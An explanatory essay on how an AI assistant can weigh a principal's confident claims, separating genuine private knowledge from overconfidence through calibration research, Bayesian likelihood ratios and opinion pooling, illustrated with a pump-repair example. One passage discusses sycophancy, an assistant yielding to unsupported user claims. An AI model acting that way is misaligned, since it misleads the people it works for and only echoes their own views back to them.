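# Telling a principal's genuine private knowledge apart from overconfidence

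## The problem and the ideas it rests on

An AI assistant works for a principal, usually the user who gives it instructions and sometimes a person who oversees its work. When the two disagree about a matter of fact, the principal may have private knowledge, meaning relevant information that the assistant lacks, or may be overconfident, meaning more confident than their accuracy warrants. These cases can look identical to the assistant, because in both the principal makes a confident statement. Most of the tools for telling them apart come from work on human experts that long predates AI assistants, chiefly in forecasting, medical diagnosis and the psychology of judgment.

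A maintenance engineer says she is 90% sure that a pump is failing because of a faulty bearing. The assistant has read the pump's sensor logs, which she can also see, and puts the probability at 20%. What could explain the difference?

- She observed something. She heard a grinding noise or smelled burnt grease, and no sensor records either.
- She reads the same logs better. She has watched other pumps fail and recognises a pattern that means little to the assistant.
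- She is merely sure. Perhaps the last pump she repaired had a bad bearing, and that one comes easily to mind.

These can occur together. She may have heard a real noise and made too much of it. The example also doesn't establish that the assistant's 20% is correct, since the assistant could be misreading the logs.

### What a person may know

An observation and a skill are both private knowledge, but a skill is much harder to share. Once the engineer mentions the noise, the assistant has that information too. Skilled judgement can be difficult to put into words. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) note in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* that hospital nurses often recognise a worsening patient by intuition rather than from routine vital signs. They reviewed what triggers the worry, partly to help nurses explain it. A nurse who cannot yet do so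 may still be right, so the lack of an explanation is only weak evidence that a claim is unfounded.

Worry can be informative even when the person can't explain it. At an Australian health service, staff asked parents "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before each set of vital signs. Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*, describe nearly 190,000 answers concerning more than 24,000 children. Fewer than 5% of parents reported worry. Of the children whose parents did, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. After adjustment for other variables, worry was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was, and in about 19% of cases it came before the first abnormal reading. These figures may somewhat overstate how well parents' worry predicts deterioration, because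 staff escalated care when a parent was worried, which could itself have sent some children to intensive care. But the children of worried parents also went onto mechanical ventilation more often (1.1% compared with 0.2%), which is hard to attribute to a parent's anxiety.

All of this concerns beliefs about the world, which the principal and the assistant can both get wrong. People also tell an assistant what they want. If the engineer would rather replace the whole pump than spend another weekend on it, that is a preference, and there is no figure like the 20% to weigh against it. If she says she is working nights this week, that is a fact about her own life, which she normally knows better than the assistant does.

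Reports about oneself can't always be cleanly separated from claims about the world. "I'll have it apart in an hour" sounds like a report about herself, but it is a forecast, and she can be wrong about it as she can about the bearing. A report about oneself can also be evidence about something else. Under a scheme called Martha's Rule, English hospitals ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) lists 448 calls about acute deterioration that the patient's answer prompted, and 80% of them led to a transfer or a change in treatment. The patient is the authority on how she feels, but a doctor may know better what the feeling indicates about her illness, because that is a question about the world.

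### Three forms of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three mistakes that the word "overconfidence" covers. Overestimation is overrating one's performance, as when a student thinks he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is overrating one's rank, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty. When people are asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, the range is usually too narrow. *Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) notes that such ranges contain the truth as little as half the time.

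A person can make one of these mistakes without making the others. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes each, some easy and some very hard. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71, students overrated their own scores by 0.79 points but underrated themselves against another student by 1.36 points. On the easy quizzes, they underrated their own scores by 0.22 points and overrated themselves against another student by 0.48 points.

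Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Their estimates of both are therefore pulled toward what they expected beforehand, with a stronger pull on their estimates of others. After a very hard quiz, a student overestimates her own score a little and everyone else's a lot, so she also underestimates her rank.

Excessive certainty showed no such reversal, as the students were too sure on both easy and hard quizzes. On average, they were 90.5% confident in their ranges, which contained the true score 73.1% of the time. Although their stated confidence was wrong, the ranges were still informative, because students who gave wider ranges after a quiz tended to make less accurate estimates (a correlation of 0.54 for their own scores).

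In the pump case, the mistake to worry about is excessive certainty. The engineer has made one claim that is either true or false, and Moore and Healy point out that for a single claim, being too sure is the same as overrating one's performance. Whether she also thinks she is the best engineer on the site, and whether she is right about that, are separate questions.

Researchers disagree about whether overconfidence is a stable trait that the assistant could learn to expect from the engineer. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) found that people who overrated their performance or rank on one task often did not on another. Excessive certainty was more consistent across tasks, but different ways of asking people how sure they were agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.11 in one study. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick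 and Soll (2026) applied the methods of personality research and found a stable core common to all three forms of overconfidence, though they acknowledge that individual measures tend to correlate only modestly. Either way, one instance of the engineer being too sure is weak evidence for judging her next claim.

### Overconfident and informed, calibrated and empty

She could be overconfident about the bearing and still know something about it, because people can have calibration without resolution, or the reverse. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 80% of what a well-calibrated person calls 80% likely turns out true. Resolution is how well a person's forecasts separate cases that turn out differently, whatever numbers the person attaches to them.

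Doctors' predictions are clear examples. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009) describes outpatient physicians who overestimated the chance of pneumonia but were sensitive to which symptoms predicted it better. Predictions of survival in advanced cancer are similar. The review *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* includes a Japanese study of 2,036 patients in which only 35% of doctors' predictions fell within a third of the actual survival time, and 45% were too long. Yet predicted and actual survival had a rank correlation of 0.69, meaning that the patients whom doctors expected to live longer mostly did.

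The oncologists in *Disarming the guarded prognosis* were better calibrated than the Japanese doctors and about as good at judging which patients would live longer. Half of the oncologists' patients lived at least as long as the predicted midpoint, as good calibration requires, and the rank correlation was 0.60. The comparison is rough because the patients and the questions differed, but it suggests that someone who knew of the Japanese doctors' bias and allowed for it could learn about as much from them as from the oncologists.

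Economists can be overconfident and still have real information. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American panel. The forecasters were 53% confident in their accuracy but were right 23% of the time. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right two-thirds of the time.

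Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, used the same survey to find the source of the excess. The survey form shows each forecaster the latest official figures, so the researchers could estimate how much of a forecaster's change of mind came from public news and from earlier beliefs. They treat the rest as private information, and forecasters revised their forecasts too much in response to it. In the models that best fit the data, forecasters underestimate the standard deviation of the noise in their private information by a factor of 2 to 5. The weight a signal deserves in such models is proportional to its precision, which is the inverse square of that standard deviation, so forecasters treat their private information as 4 to 25 times as precise as it is.

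Errors fell when Adam and colleagues replaced each forecaster's private component with the panel's average, which cancels much of the individual noise. This is consistent with the private components containing real signal as well as noise. But errors would also fall if they contained hardly any signal, so the evidence for real knowledge comes more from the fit of the whole model than from this test.

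A person can also be well calibrated and useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration but no resolution. Resolution is not enough for the assistant's purposes either. An engineer who read the logs exactly as the assistant does would also say 20% and might build up a good record, but she would tell the assistant nothing new. The assistant needs to know whether her belief carries information beyond the evidence they share. Scoring rules (formulas that grade probability forecasts against outcomes) do not measure that unless someone also scores the assistant's forecasts made without her.

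### Odds and Bayes' rule

How much a piece of evidence should change a belief has a standard answer, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The engineer's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and the assistant's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, then becomes a single multiplication:

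odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

For example, the clinical primer *Likelihood ratios* puts the prevalence of one common form of glaucoma among South Indians over 40 at about 2.5%, which is odds of 1 to 39. If a test comes back positive for 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, its likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8. After a positive result, the odds are 8 to 39, and the probability is 8/47, about 17%. Glaucoma is now almost seven times as likely as before, but the patient still probably does not have it. A test that came back positive equally often in both groups would have a ratio of 1, and its result would not change the odds.

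A person's statement is evidence in the same sense. The assistant needs to know how much more likely the engineer would be to say "bearing, 90%" if the bearing were at fault than if something else were. If she blames the bearing whenever a pump fails, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her certainty doesn't matter. If she seldom blames it wrongly, the ratio is high, even if her "90%" should have been 70%. Mills and colleagues' figures imply that a parent's worry had a likelihood ratio of roughly 3.5 to 4 for intensive care. That is enough to matter, but more than nine in ten of the children whose parents were worried still never needed intensive care.

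### Yielding and dismissing

The assistant can go wrong with the engineer in two directions. It can yield to an empty claim, moving toward her 90% when she had nothing behind it. Or it can dismiss a real one, staying at 20% when she had heard the bearing grind. How the pump turns out does not settle which error the assistant made, if any. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, because an unsupported assertion can happen to be true and credible evidence can point the wrong way. (Sycophancy is the name for the yielding error when the claim is a user's, and current language models differ widely in how prone they are to it.)

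If the engineer is wrong and the assistant yields, the plant loses a day while a crew strips a sound bearing and the actual fault continues. She may also become more confident, because the assistant's agreement looks like a second opinion when it only repeats her own. If she is right and the assistant dismisses her, the bearing seizes, and she may be less willing to mention the next noise.

In hospitals, dismissing someone's concerns can lead to a death. Martha Mills, who was 13, developed sepsis at King's College Hospital in London, and nobody listened to her family's concerns. According to the BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England*, a coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived with an earlier move to intensive care and appropriate treatment. The rule named after her lets families, patients and staff call for a rapid review. NHS England counted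 13,481 calls by March 2026, of which 32% concerned acute deterioration. The share was 60% for calls from staff, 29% for families and 20% for patients themselves. Many of the remaining calls revealed medication problems, delayed tests or poor communication. About one call in 23 ended with the patient moving to intensive or other specialist care.

Staff had usually recorded an early warning score, which combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature, before the calls that did concern acute deterioration. In 81% of those cases the score would not have triggered a review, yet 69% of these patients went on to a transfer or a change in treatment. Many callers had evidently noticed something that the score left out. The 81% figure doesn't measure how often the score misses a sick patient, because patients with alarming scores would often have had a review already, so their families had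 less reason to call.

A hospital can tolerate many unnecessary calls because an unnecessary review does much less harm than a missed case of sepsis. The same reasoning applies to the pump. If opening the bearing housing takes ten minutes and a seized bearing would stop the plant, the assistant can keep its estimate at 20% and still recommend opening the housing first. If the inspection means shutting down for a day, 20% may not be enough to justify it, and it becomes worth finding out what the engineer knows.

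## How far a stated belief should move the assistant

The assistant can treat the engineer's statement as data, much as it treats a sensor reading. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, built the first theory of consulting experts that was fully consistent with the Bayesian view, in which a probability is someone's degree of belief. On this view, consulting an expert is like running an experiment, because nobody knows the result beforehand. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, describes how Morris went on to distinguish what a probability means to the expert from what it means to the person consulting her. The engineer's 90% sums up what she knows, and the assistant has to interpret it as new information.

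The assistant can therefore use her statement without knowing her reasons, but it needs the statement's likelihood ratio. Following Morris, it can imagine that an honest clairvoyant has told it the bearing is at fault, and ask how likely the engineer would then be to say what she said. It then asks the same question for a sound bearing and divides the first probability by the second.

If engineers like her blame the bearing in 80% of bearing faults and in 10% of other faults, the ratio is 8. Her belief then raises the assistant's odds from 1:4 to 2:1, and its probability from 20% to 67%. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability rises to 27%. Most of the difference comes from false alarms. Raising only the false alarm rate to 40% would cut the ratio from 8 to 2, while lowering only the share of bearing faults caught to 60% would cut it to 6. Her record of correctly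 identified bearing faults is therefore a poor guide unless the assistant also knows how often she blamed sound bearings.

The ratio also has to take account of everything the assistant already knows, here called K:

odds given K and her statement = odds given K × P(statement | bearing fault, K) / P(statement | other fault, K)

Leaving out K is an easy mistake. An engineer who reads the logs exactly as the assistant does might score 80% and 10% over all pump failures, because logs are often informative. But if she has only today's logs, she will make the same statement whether or not the bearing is at fault. Given K, the ratio is close to 1 and the assistant should stay at 20%, however sure she sounds. Valsecchi mentions Simon French's extreme case of a yes-man, whose client might change his mind on hearing his own opinions repeated. An assistant runs the same risk if the engineer has already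 read its report.

### Multiplying two opinions

Often the assistant has no figures for how often engineers blame the bearing, only her probability and its own. Suppose for now that she has heard a noise but has not seen the logs. She and the assistant start from the same base rate, the share of such failures that bearings cause, and each updates it on different evidence:

assistant's odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio of the logs

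engineer's odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio of the noise

Someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the base-rate odds by both ratios, provided the evidence is independent. That means that, for someone who already knew whether the bearing was at fault, the noise would give no further clue to what the logs contain. Multiplying the two opinions brings in both ratios but includes the base rate twice, so one copy has to come out:

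combined odds = assistant's odds × engineer's odds / base-rate odds

*Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (2013) gives the rule in this form, and Genest and Schervish (1985) derived a similar product formula in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*. If bearings cause 30% of failures, the base-rate odds are 3 to 7. If the assistant takes her 90% at face value, the combined odds are (1/4 × 9) / (3/7), or 5.25, a probability of 84%.

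It may be wrong to take her 90% at face value. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) describes the common remedy of replacing a forecaster's number with the frequency observed when the forecaster gives it. If it rains on 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the 30% becomes 20%. If the engineer's 90% claims come true 60% of the time, her odds become 3 to 2 and the combined probability is 47%. Although she overstates her probability by 30 percentage points, her claim should still more than double the assistant's estimate, because 60% is well above the base rate. If her 90% claims came true only 30% of the time, which is the base rate, her claim should not change the estimate.

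The corrected figure applies only to the setting it came from. If she is right 60% of the time when the base rate is 30%, her judgment has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. At a plant where bearings cause only 10% of failures, the same ratio would make her right about 28% of the time.

Some versions of the rule omit the base rate. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved, for quantities on a continuous scale, that a decision maker should multiply their own probabilities by a calibrated expert's and rescale the result. For the pump, this gives 69%, the same as the longer rule with a base rate of 50%. Dietrich and List argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) that the shorter version suits people with no shared background information. Two mechanics who know only the 30% base rate share that information, so both would say 30%. Multiplying their odds without dividing by the base-rate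 odds would give 16%, though neither has any evidence that makes the bearing less likely.

Multiplication can push the answer beyond both opinions, which is sometimes correct. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each start from a much lower probability and reach 90% using separate evidence. The panel's joint probability should then be above 90%, because the group has more evidence than any one member.

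### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement means much less when people have seen the same evidence. Suppose the logs had pointed to the bearing, and the engineer and the assistant had both read them and arrived at 70%. The rule would give 93%, but the answer should still be 70% because both relied on the same logs.

To avoid double counting, the assistant should divide the person's stated odds by the odds that all the shared evidence supports, instead of by the base-rate odds. In the original pump example, the engineer could see the logs. If she read them as the assistant did and then heard the noise, her 90% already includes everything the assistant knows. The shared evidence supports odds of 1 to 4. Dividing her 9 to 1 by those odds, then multiplying by the assistant's own 1 to 4, gives 9 to 1 again. If her 90% is reliable, the assistant should adopt it. The earlier 84% would be too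 low, because it counts the logs against the bearing twice. Double counting can therefore lead the assistant to give her too little weight as well as too much.

She and the assistant might also have only the same logs but read them differently. For opinions based on the same information, Dietrich and List favour geometric averaging, which for two equally weighted opinions means multiplying the odds and taking the square root. That gives the pump odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. Equal weights make sense only if the two are equally good at reading logs. If she has no skill that the assistant lacks, it has no reason to move from its estimate of 20%.

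In real cases, the principal's evidence is often only partly independent of the assistant's. She may have glanced at the logs, or the noise and an odd vibration reading may have the same cause. Dietrich and List point out that the joint strength of two correlated pieces of evidence is not the product of their separate strengths. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* makes a related criticism of Morris's multiplicative rule, which was meant to save decision makers from working out a complicated likelihood function. The rule gives them no way to express how far their own assessment and the expert's depend on each other, and calibrating the expert properly requires the work that the rule was meant to avoid. For the assistant, part of that work may be as simple as asking whether she has looked at the logs.

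### Calibrated for whom?

*Calibration and the Expert Problem* (*Management Science*, 1986) argues that calibration can't be usefully defined without reference to the person taking the advice. This casts doubt on the earlier assumption that anyone could use her record to correct her 90% to 60%.

Suppose an engineer has said 100 times that she is 90% sure a bearing is at fault, and she was right 90 times, so she is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. The assistant checks the logs for each case. In 80 cases they also pointed to the bearing, and she was right in 78. In the other 20 they pointed to something else, and she was right in 12. Today she is 90% sure again, but the logs point to something else, so the assistant should put the probability that she is right at about 60%. An adviser who had never seen the logs could not divide her record this way and would be right to say 90%. An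 adviser with a vibration sensor might divide it differently and get a third figure.

According to Valsecchi, the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1982 called an expert "probability calibrated" if the decision maker would adopt the expert's opinion as their own. Ordinary calibration is enough for a decision maker who knows nothing about the case beyond the forecast. An assistant usually knows more than that, so it needs to know how often she is right when it disagrees with her. Counting only those disagreements leaves a smaller sample, 20 cases here instead of 100.

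The same problem arises when a person takes advice from a model. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) cites Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, who showed that predictions calibrated on a model's own data may not let a better-informed person find the best policy. People often keep a human expert in the process because they expect the expert to know something the model doesn't, even though they sometimes claim that calibration is enough for a good decision.

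### What Aumann's theorem assumes

The engineer and the assistant could instead keep talking until they agree. A theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) seems to support this. If two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal, even if they have quite different information. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

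The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that both people commonly know to contain the truth. Because the first person's probability is common knowledge, it must be the same for every piece of information she could have received within that set, so it must equal the event's probability over the whole set. The same is true of the second person's probability, so the two are equal.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

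If each might have tossed the coin several times, neither can tell from the other's probability alone how much evidence is behind it. Three heads and one tail also give 2/3, and one head and three tails also give 1/3. Someone who saw three heads and one tail should move to 4/7, or 57%, if the other's 1/3 came from a single toss, but to 1/2 if it came from four. In Aumann's setting, the two would eventually agree if they kept exchanging revised probabilities.

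Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for the engineer and the assistant. They have no common prior, because hers comes from the pumps she has repaired and the assistant's comes largely from its training. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers a common prior a very strong assumption for a person and an AI, and unlikely even for two people. The theorem also assumes that both draw the right conclusions from their evidence. Aumann recognised that people who respect each other may still disagree because each suspects the other of systematic bias. Overconfidence is one such bias, and the assistant's main problem is to judge whether the engineer has it, but the theorem assumes she doesn't.

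Trust is another difficulty. Aumann notes that if two people trust each other, they can make their probabilities common knowledge by telling each other what they are. But the engineer may suspect that the assistant says 20% out of routine caution, and the assistant may suspect that she says 90% to get a new pump.

Even ideal reasoners may need a long conversation to agree. Nayebi recounts computer scientist Scott Aaronson's result that two people with a common prior need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ, however many possibilities there are. Nayebi's own bound doesn't assume a common prior, and the number of messages then also grows with the number of possible states of the task, which can be enormous.

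*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect rationality with a form of calibration that, like Lindley's, involves the other party. Across all the occasions when a model predicts 40% after a doctor predicts 70%, the event should occur 40% of the time, and the same should hold for every other pair of numbers. If the doctor's replies meet the same condition, then over a long enough run the two come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases, within a worst-case limit of 1,000 rounds. When they come this close, their final predictions are also more accurate than their initial ones. The paper gives a procedure that makes any model approximately meet the condition, whoever it talks to, but the person has to meet it too, and an overconfident person may not.

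Agreeing is also different from pooling knowledge, as *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) notes in discussing earlier agreement theorems. Suppose two people each see one of two fair coins and want to know whether the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although they could work out the answer by sharing what they saw. If the engineer describes the noise, the assistant may learn more than it would from many rounds of exchanging percentages.

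### Where the likelihoods could come from

The likelihoods in the pump example were assumed, but it is better to estimate them from records of what people said and what turned out to be true. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) did this for images in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. They estimated how often people give each label to each kind of object, such as how often they call a bear a dog, and used those frequencies to update an image classifier's probabilities. In one case the classifier, after correction for overconfidence, gave a 78% probability that an image showed a bear. A person said "dog", and the combined probability of a bear fell only to 74%.

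On one set of images, people were wrong 4.62% of the time, the classifier 6.10% and the combination of the two 2.85%. On a set of distorted images, the error rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%, respectively. The method worked with as few as ten labelled images, partly because it started by assuming that people were about as accurate as the classifier had been on its training images.

These results are encouraging for the pump case, with two reservations. Once the true label was known, the human labels and the classifier's predictions depended on each other only weakly, so treating them as independent did little harm, but an engineer and an assistant who rely on the same logs may be much less independent. Kerrigan and colleagues also picked each human label at random from several annotators, so their likelihoods describe annotators in general. That supports using figures for "engineers like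 her", but it doesn't help the assistant tell whether she is better or worse than those engineers.

When few outcomes are available, the assistant can also use what it knows about the people involved. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) accounts for experts' bias, calibration, accuracy and dependence on one another, and shows that knowing how accurate they are relative to each other can be enough to combine their probabilities.

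With no record, the assistant has to estimate the likelihoods itself. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, test whether a language model's probabilities are consistent with each other. They ask it for a prior, for the probability of some evidence if a claim is true and if it is false, and for an updated probability, then compare the update with Bayes' rule. A model that answers 20%, 80% and 10% should update to 67%, and if it gives 85%, it has moved further than its own figures justify. This test works without knowing whether the claim is true, but for the same reason it can't show that the likelihoods are right. A model could pass while greatly underestimating how often confident engineers are mistaken.

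### When the likelihoods are guesses

Suppose the assistant can't tell whether the engineer is discerning (blames the bearing in 80% of bearing faults and 10% of others) or indiscriminate (60% and 40%), and thinks the two equally likely. Averaged over both types, engineers blame the bearing in 70% of bearing faults and 25% of others, a ratio of 2.8. After hearing her blame the bearing, the assistant should therefore put the probability of a bearing fault at 41%. This is below 47%, the midpoint of the answers for the two types (67% and 27%), because indiscriminate engineers blame the bearing more often, so hearing her do so raises the probability that she is indiscriminate from 50% to 65%.

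If the assistant has no basis even for the 50%, it can keep a range of likelihoods. Valsecchi describes a model by Epstein and Schneider in which a decision maker holds a set of possible explanations and discards those that fit the observations too poorly as they accumulate. For the pump, ratios from 1.5 to 8 give probabilities from 27% to 67%. That range may be narrow enough to act on. If opening the bearing housing is worthwhile at any probability above 10%, the assistant can recommend it straight away. If a day's shutdown is worthwhile only above 50%, the assistant only has to judge whether the ratio is above 4, meaning that she is more than four times as likely to make this claim when it is true as when it is false.

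A simpler fallback is a weighted average of the two probabilities. Genest and Schervish found that this can follow from Bayes' rule when the decision maker has specified only what forecast to expect from the expert on average, and wants a formula that meets a consistency condition. With equal weights, the average for the pump is 55%. Averaging avoids the worst of the double counting, since two opinions of 70% still average 70%, but the result can never exceed the higher opinion, even when the evidence is independent. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) tested averages of human judges' estimates in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*. Their results support averaging to get well-calibrated probabilities when the estimates differ only by independent errors. When the estimates themselves are independent, the average is a good indicator of whether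 a claim is true, but not necessarily the right probability for it.

These methods usually assume that the engineer reports her belief honestly. If she wants a new pump, the assistant can allow for that by raising its estimate of how often she would blame a good bearing. But she may change what she says once she notices the discount. Valsecchi describes a model by Bayarri and DeGroot in which a decision maker weights experts by how well they have predicted, and an expert whose weight is close to zero does best by claiming certainty. If the assistant routinely treats the engineer's 90% as 60%, she may start saying 99%.

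## What credentials, experience and confidence reveal

When the assistant first works with the engineer, it has no record of her past claims. It may know her qualifications, how long she has worked on pumps, what her colleagues think of her and how sure she sounds. Each of these should change the likelihood ratio of her statement only if engineers with that feature diagnose bearings more accurately than engineers without it.

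A credential distinguishes experts from the public. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *Expert Status and Performance* that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do. But at a plant where every user is a trained engineer, the credential can't help the assistant decide which of them to believe. To decide that, it would need some measure of standing within the profession, and Burgman and colleagues tested whether standing predicts accuracy.

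### Standing among peers

In six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, animal health and ecology assessed their own and each other's expertise. Each group included relative novices and people with decades of experience. Participants first described their training and experience to one another, in some workshops for only about a minute each. They then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and everyone else would do on test questions about the workshop's topic.

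The test had five to ten questions, with answers from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. For each question, participants gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They then saw everyone's answers, discussed the differences and answered again in private. The researchers scored the best guesses by their distance from the truth, using a formula that kept one very inaccurate answer from dominating a person's score.

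The table gives the correlations. The signs in the last two columns are the reverse of the paper's, so a positive figure there means the better-regarded people were more accurate.

| Workshop topic | People | Questions | Self-rating and peer rating | Peer rating and accuracy, before discussion | Peer rating and accuracy, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
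| Biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.68 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Workshop participants agreed closely about who would do well, even when they were strangers to one another. Their ratings mostly reflected seniority, correlating significantly with years of experience in all six workshops but with publications and qualifications in only two workshops each. None of the correlations between peer rating and accuracy was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate members of a group is to test them.

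That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. In a group of 20, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to reach significance, and scores based on five to ten questions depend heavily on luck, which makes any real correlation look smaller. Most of the correlations are also in the expected direction. Pooling the six figures from before the discussion, weighted by group size, gives a correlation of about 0.19, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.37. Standing may well tell us something about accuracy, but a correlation of 0.19 would account for less than 4% of the variation, so an assistant that routinely sided with the most senior engineer would be giving standing far too much weight.

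Talking to several people was more useful. In every workshop, average accuracy improved after discussion, and the group's average answer was then about as accurate as the best-regarded person's, or more so. If the assistant can get the views of two more engineers, that will probably help more than finding out which of the three has the highest rank.

### When experience produces skill

Years of experience produce skill only if people can learn from the work. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used this point to explain why decision researchers had found experts badly flawed while cognitive scientists had found them superior to novices in almost every way. The decision researchers had looked mainly at fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge human behaviour, and the cognitive scientists at fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same.

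Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions within seconds. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had a real opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

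A burning building usually shows some sign that it is about to collapse, and a commander who has attended enough fires can learn to notice it. A stock trader can practise for thirty years without any such sign to learn from, because if public information did predict how a stock would perform, the price would already reflect it. People can still learn from experience when chance affects the results. Poker players lose many well-judged bets, but better judgment wins more often over time.

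Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected the patients and made his predictions come true.

Weather forecasting meets both conditions, since the forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right. Stewart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that forecasters predicted temperature and precipitation with high accuracy, largely agreed with one another, and outperformed an operational forecasting model.

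Long-range political forecasting is the usual contrast. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They made 82,361 predictions, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that Tetlock typically gave them three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, holding its position or gaining at the next election, and asked how likely each was. Over almost twenty years, the experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. The more famous experts were, if anything, less accurate (Colvin, 2006, *Ditch the 'Experts'*).

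Simple rules that projected the recent past forward also beat the experts, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The review reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the test was harsh. The questions were hard, and offering only three answers kept random guessers from making absurd predictions, such as that the economy would grow by a million per cent. Experts might therefore have a larger advantage over guessers outside the test.

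Tetlock's more accurate experts, whom he called foxes, were more willing to change their minds, remember their past mistakes and see the case for other outcomes. An assistant can notice these habits in conversation, even though it can't observe accuracy there. But they are weak evidence about any one person, because the link to accuracy is a tendency across many people.

Later results suggest that Kahneman and Klein went too far when they took Tetlock's results to mean that long-term political forecasting is close to impossible. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about slow developments over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which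 borders would move.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports scores for how well the forecasts separated cases that changed from cases that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Even the border forecasts all scored at least 0.75. The questions may have been easier than ones about faster-moving events, or the forecasters may have been unusually good. The paper suggests that a mixture of the two is most likely. Either way, "politics" is too broad a category for deciding whether to trust an expert.

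### Skill in one task and not the next

In Shanteau's review of the evidence, livestock judges, test pilots, astronomers and insurance analysts showed real expertise, while stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some parts of a job but not others, and they think it is typical of most professions. For example, an auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

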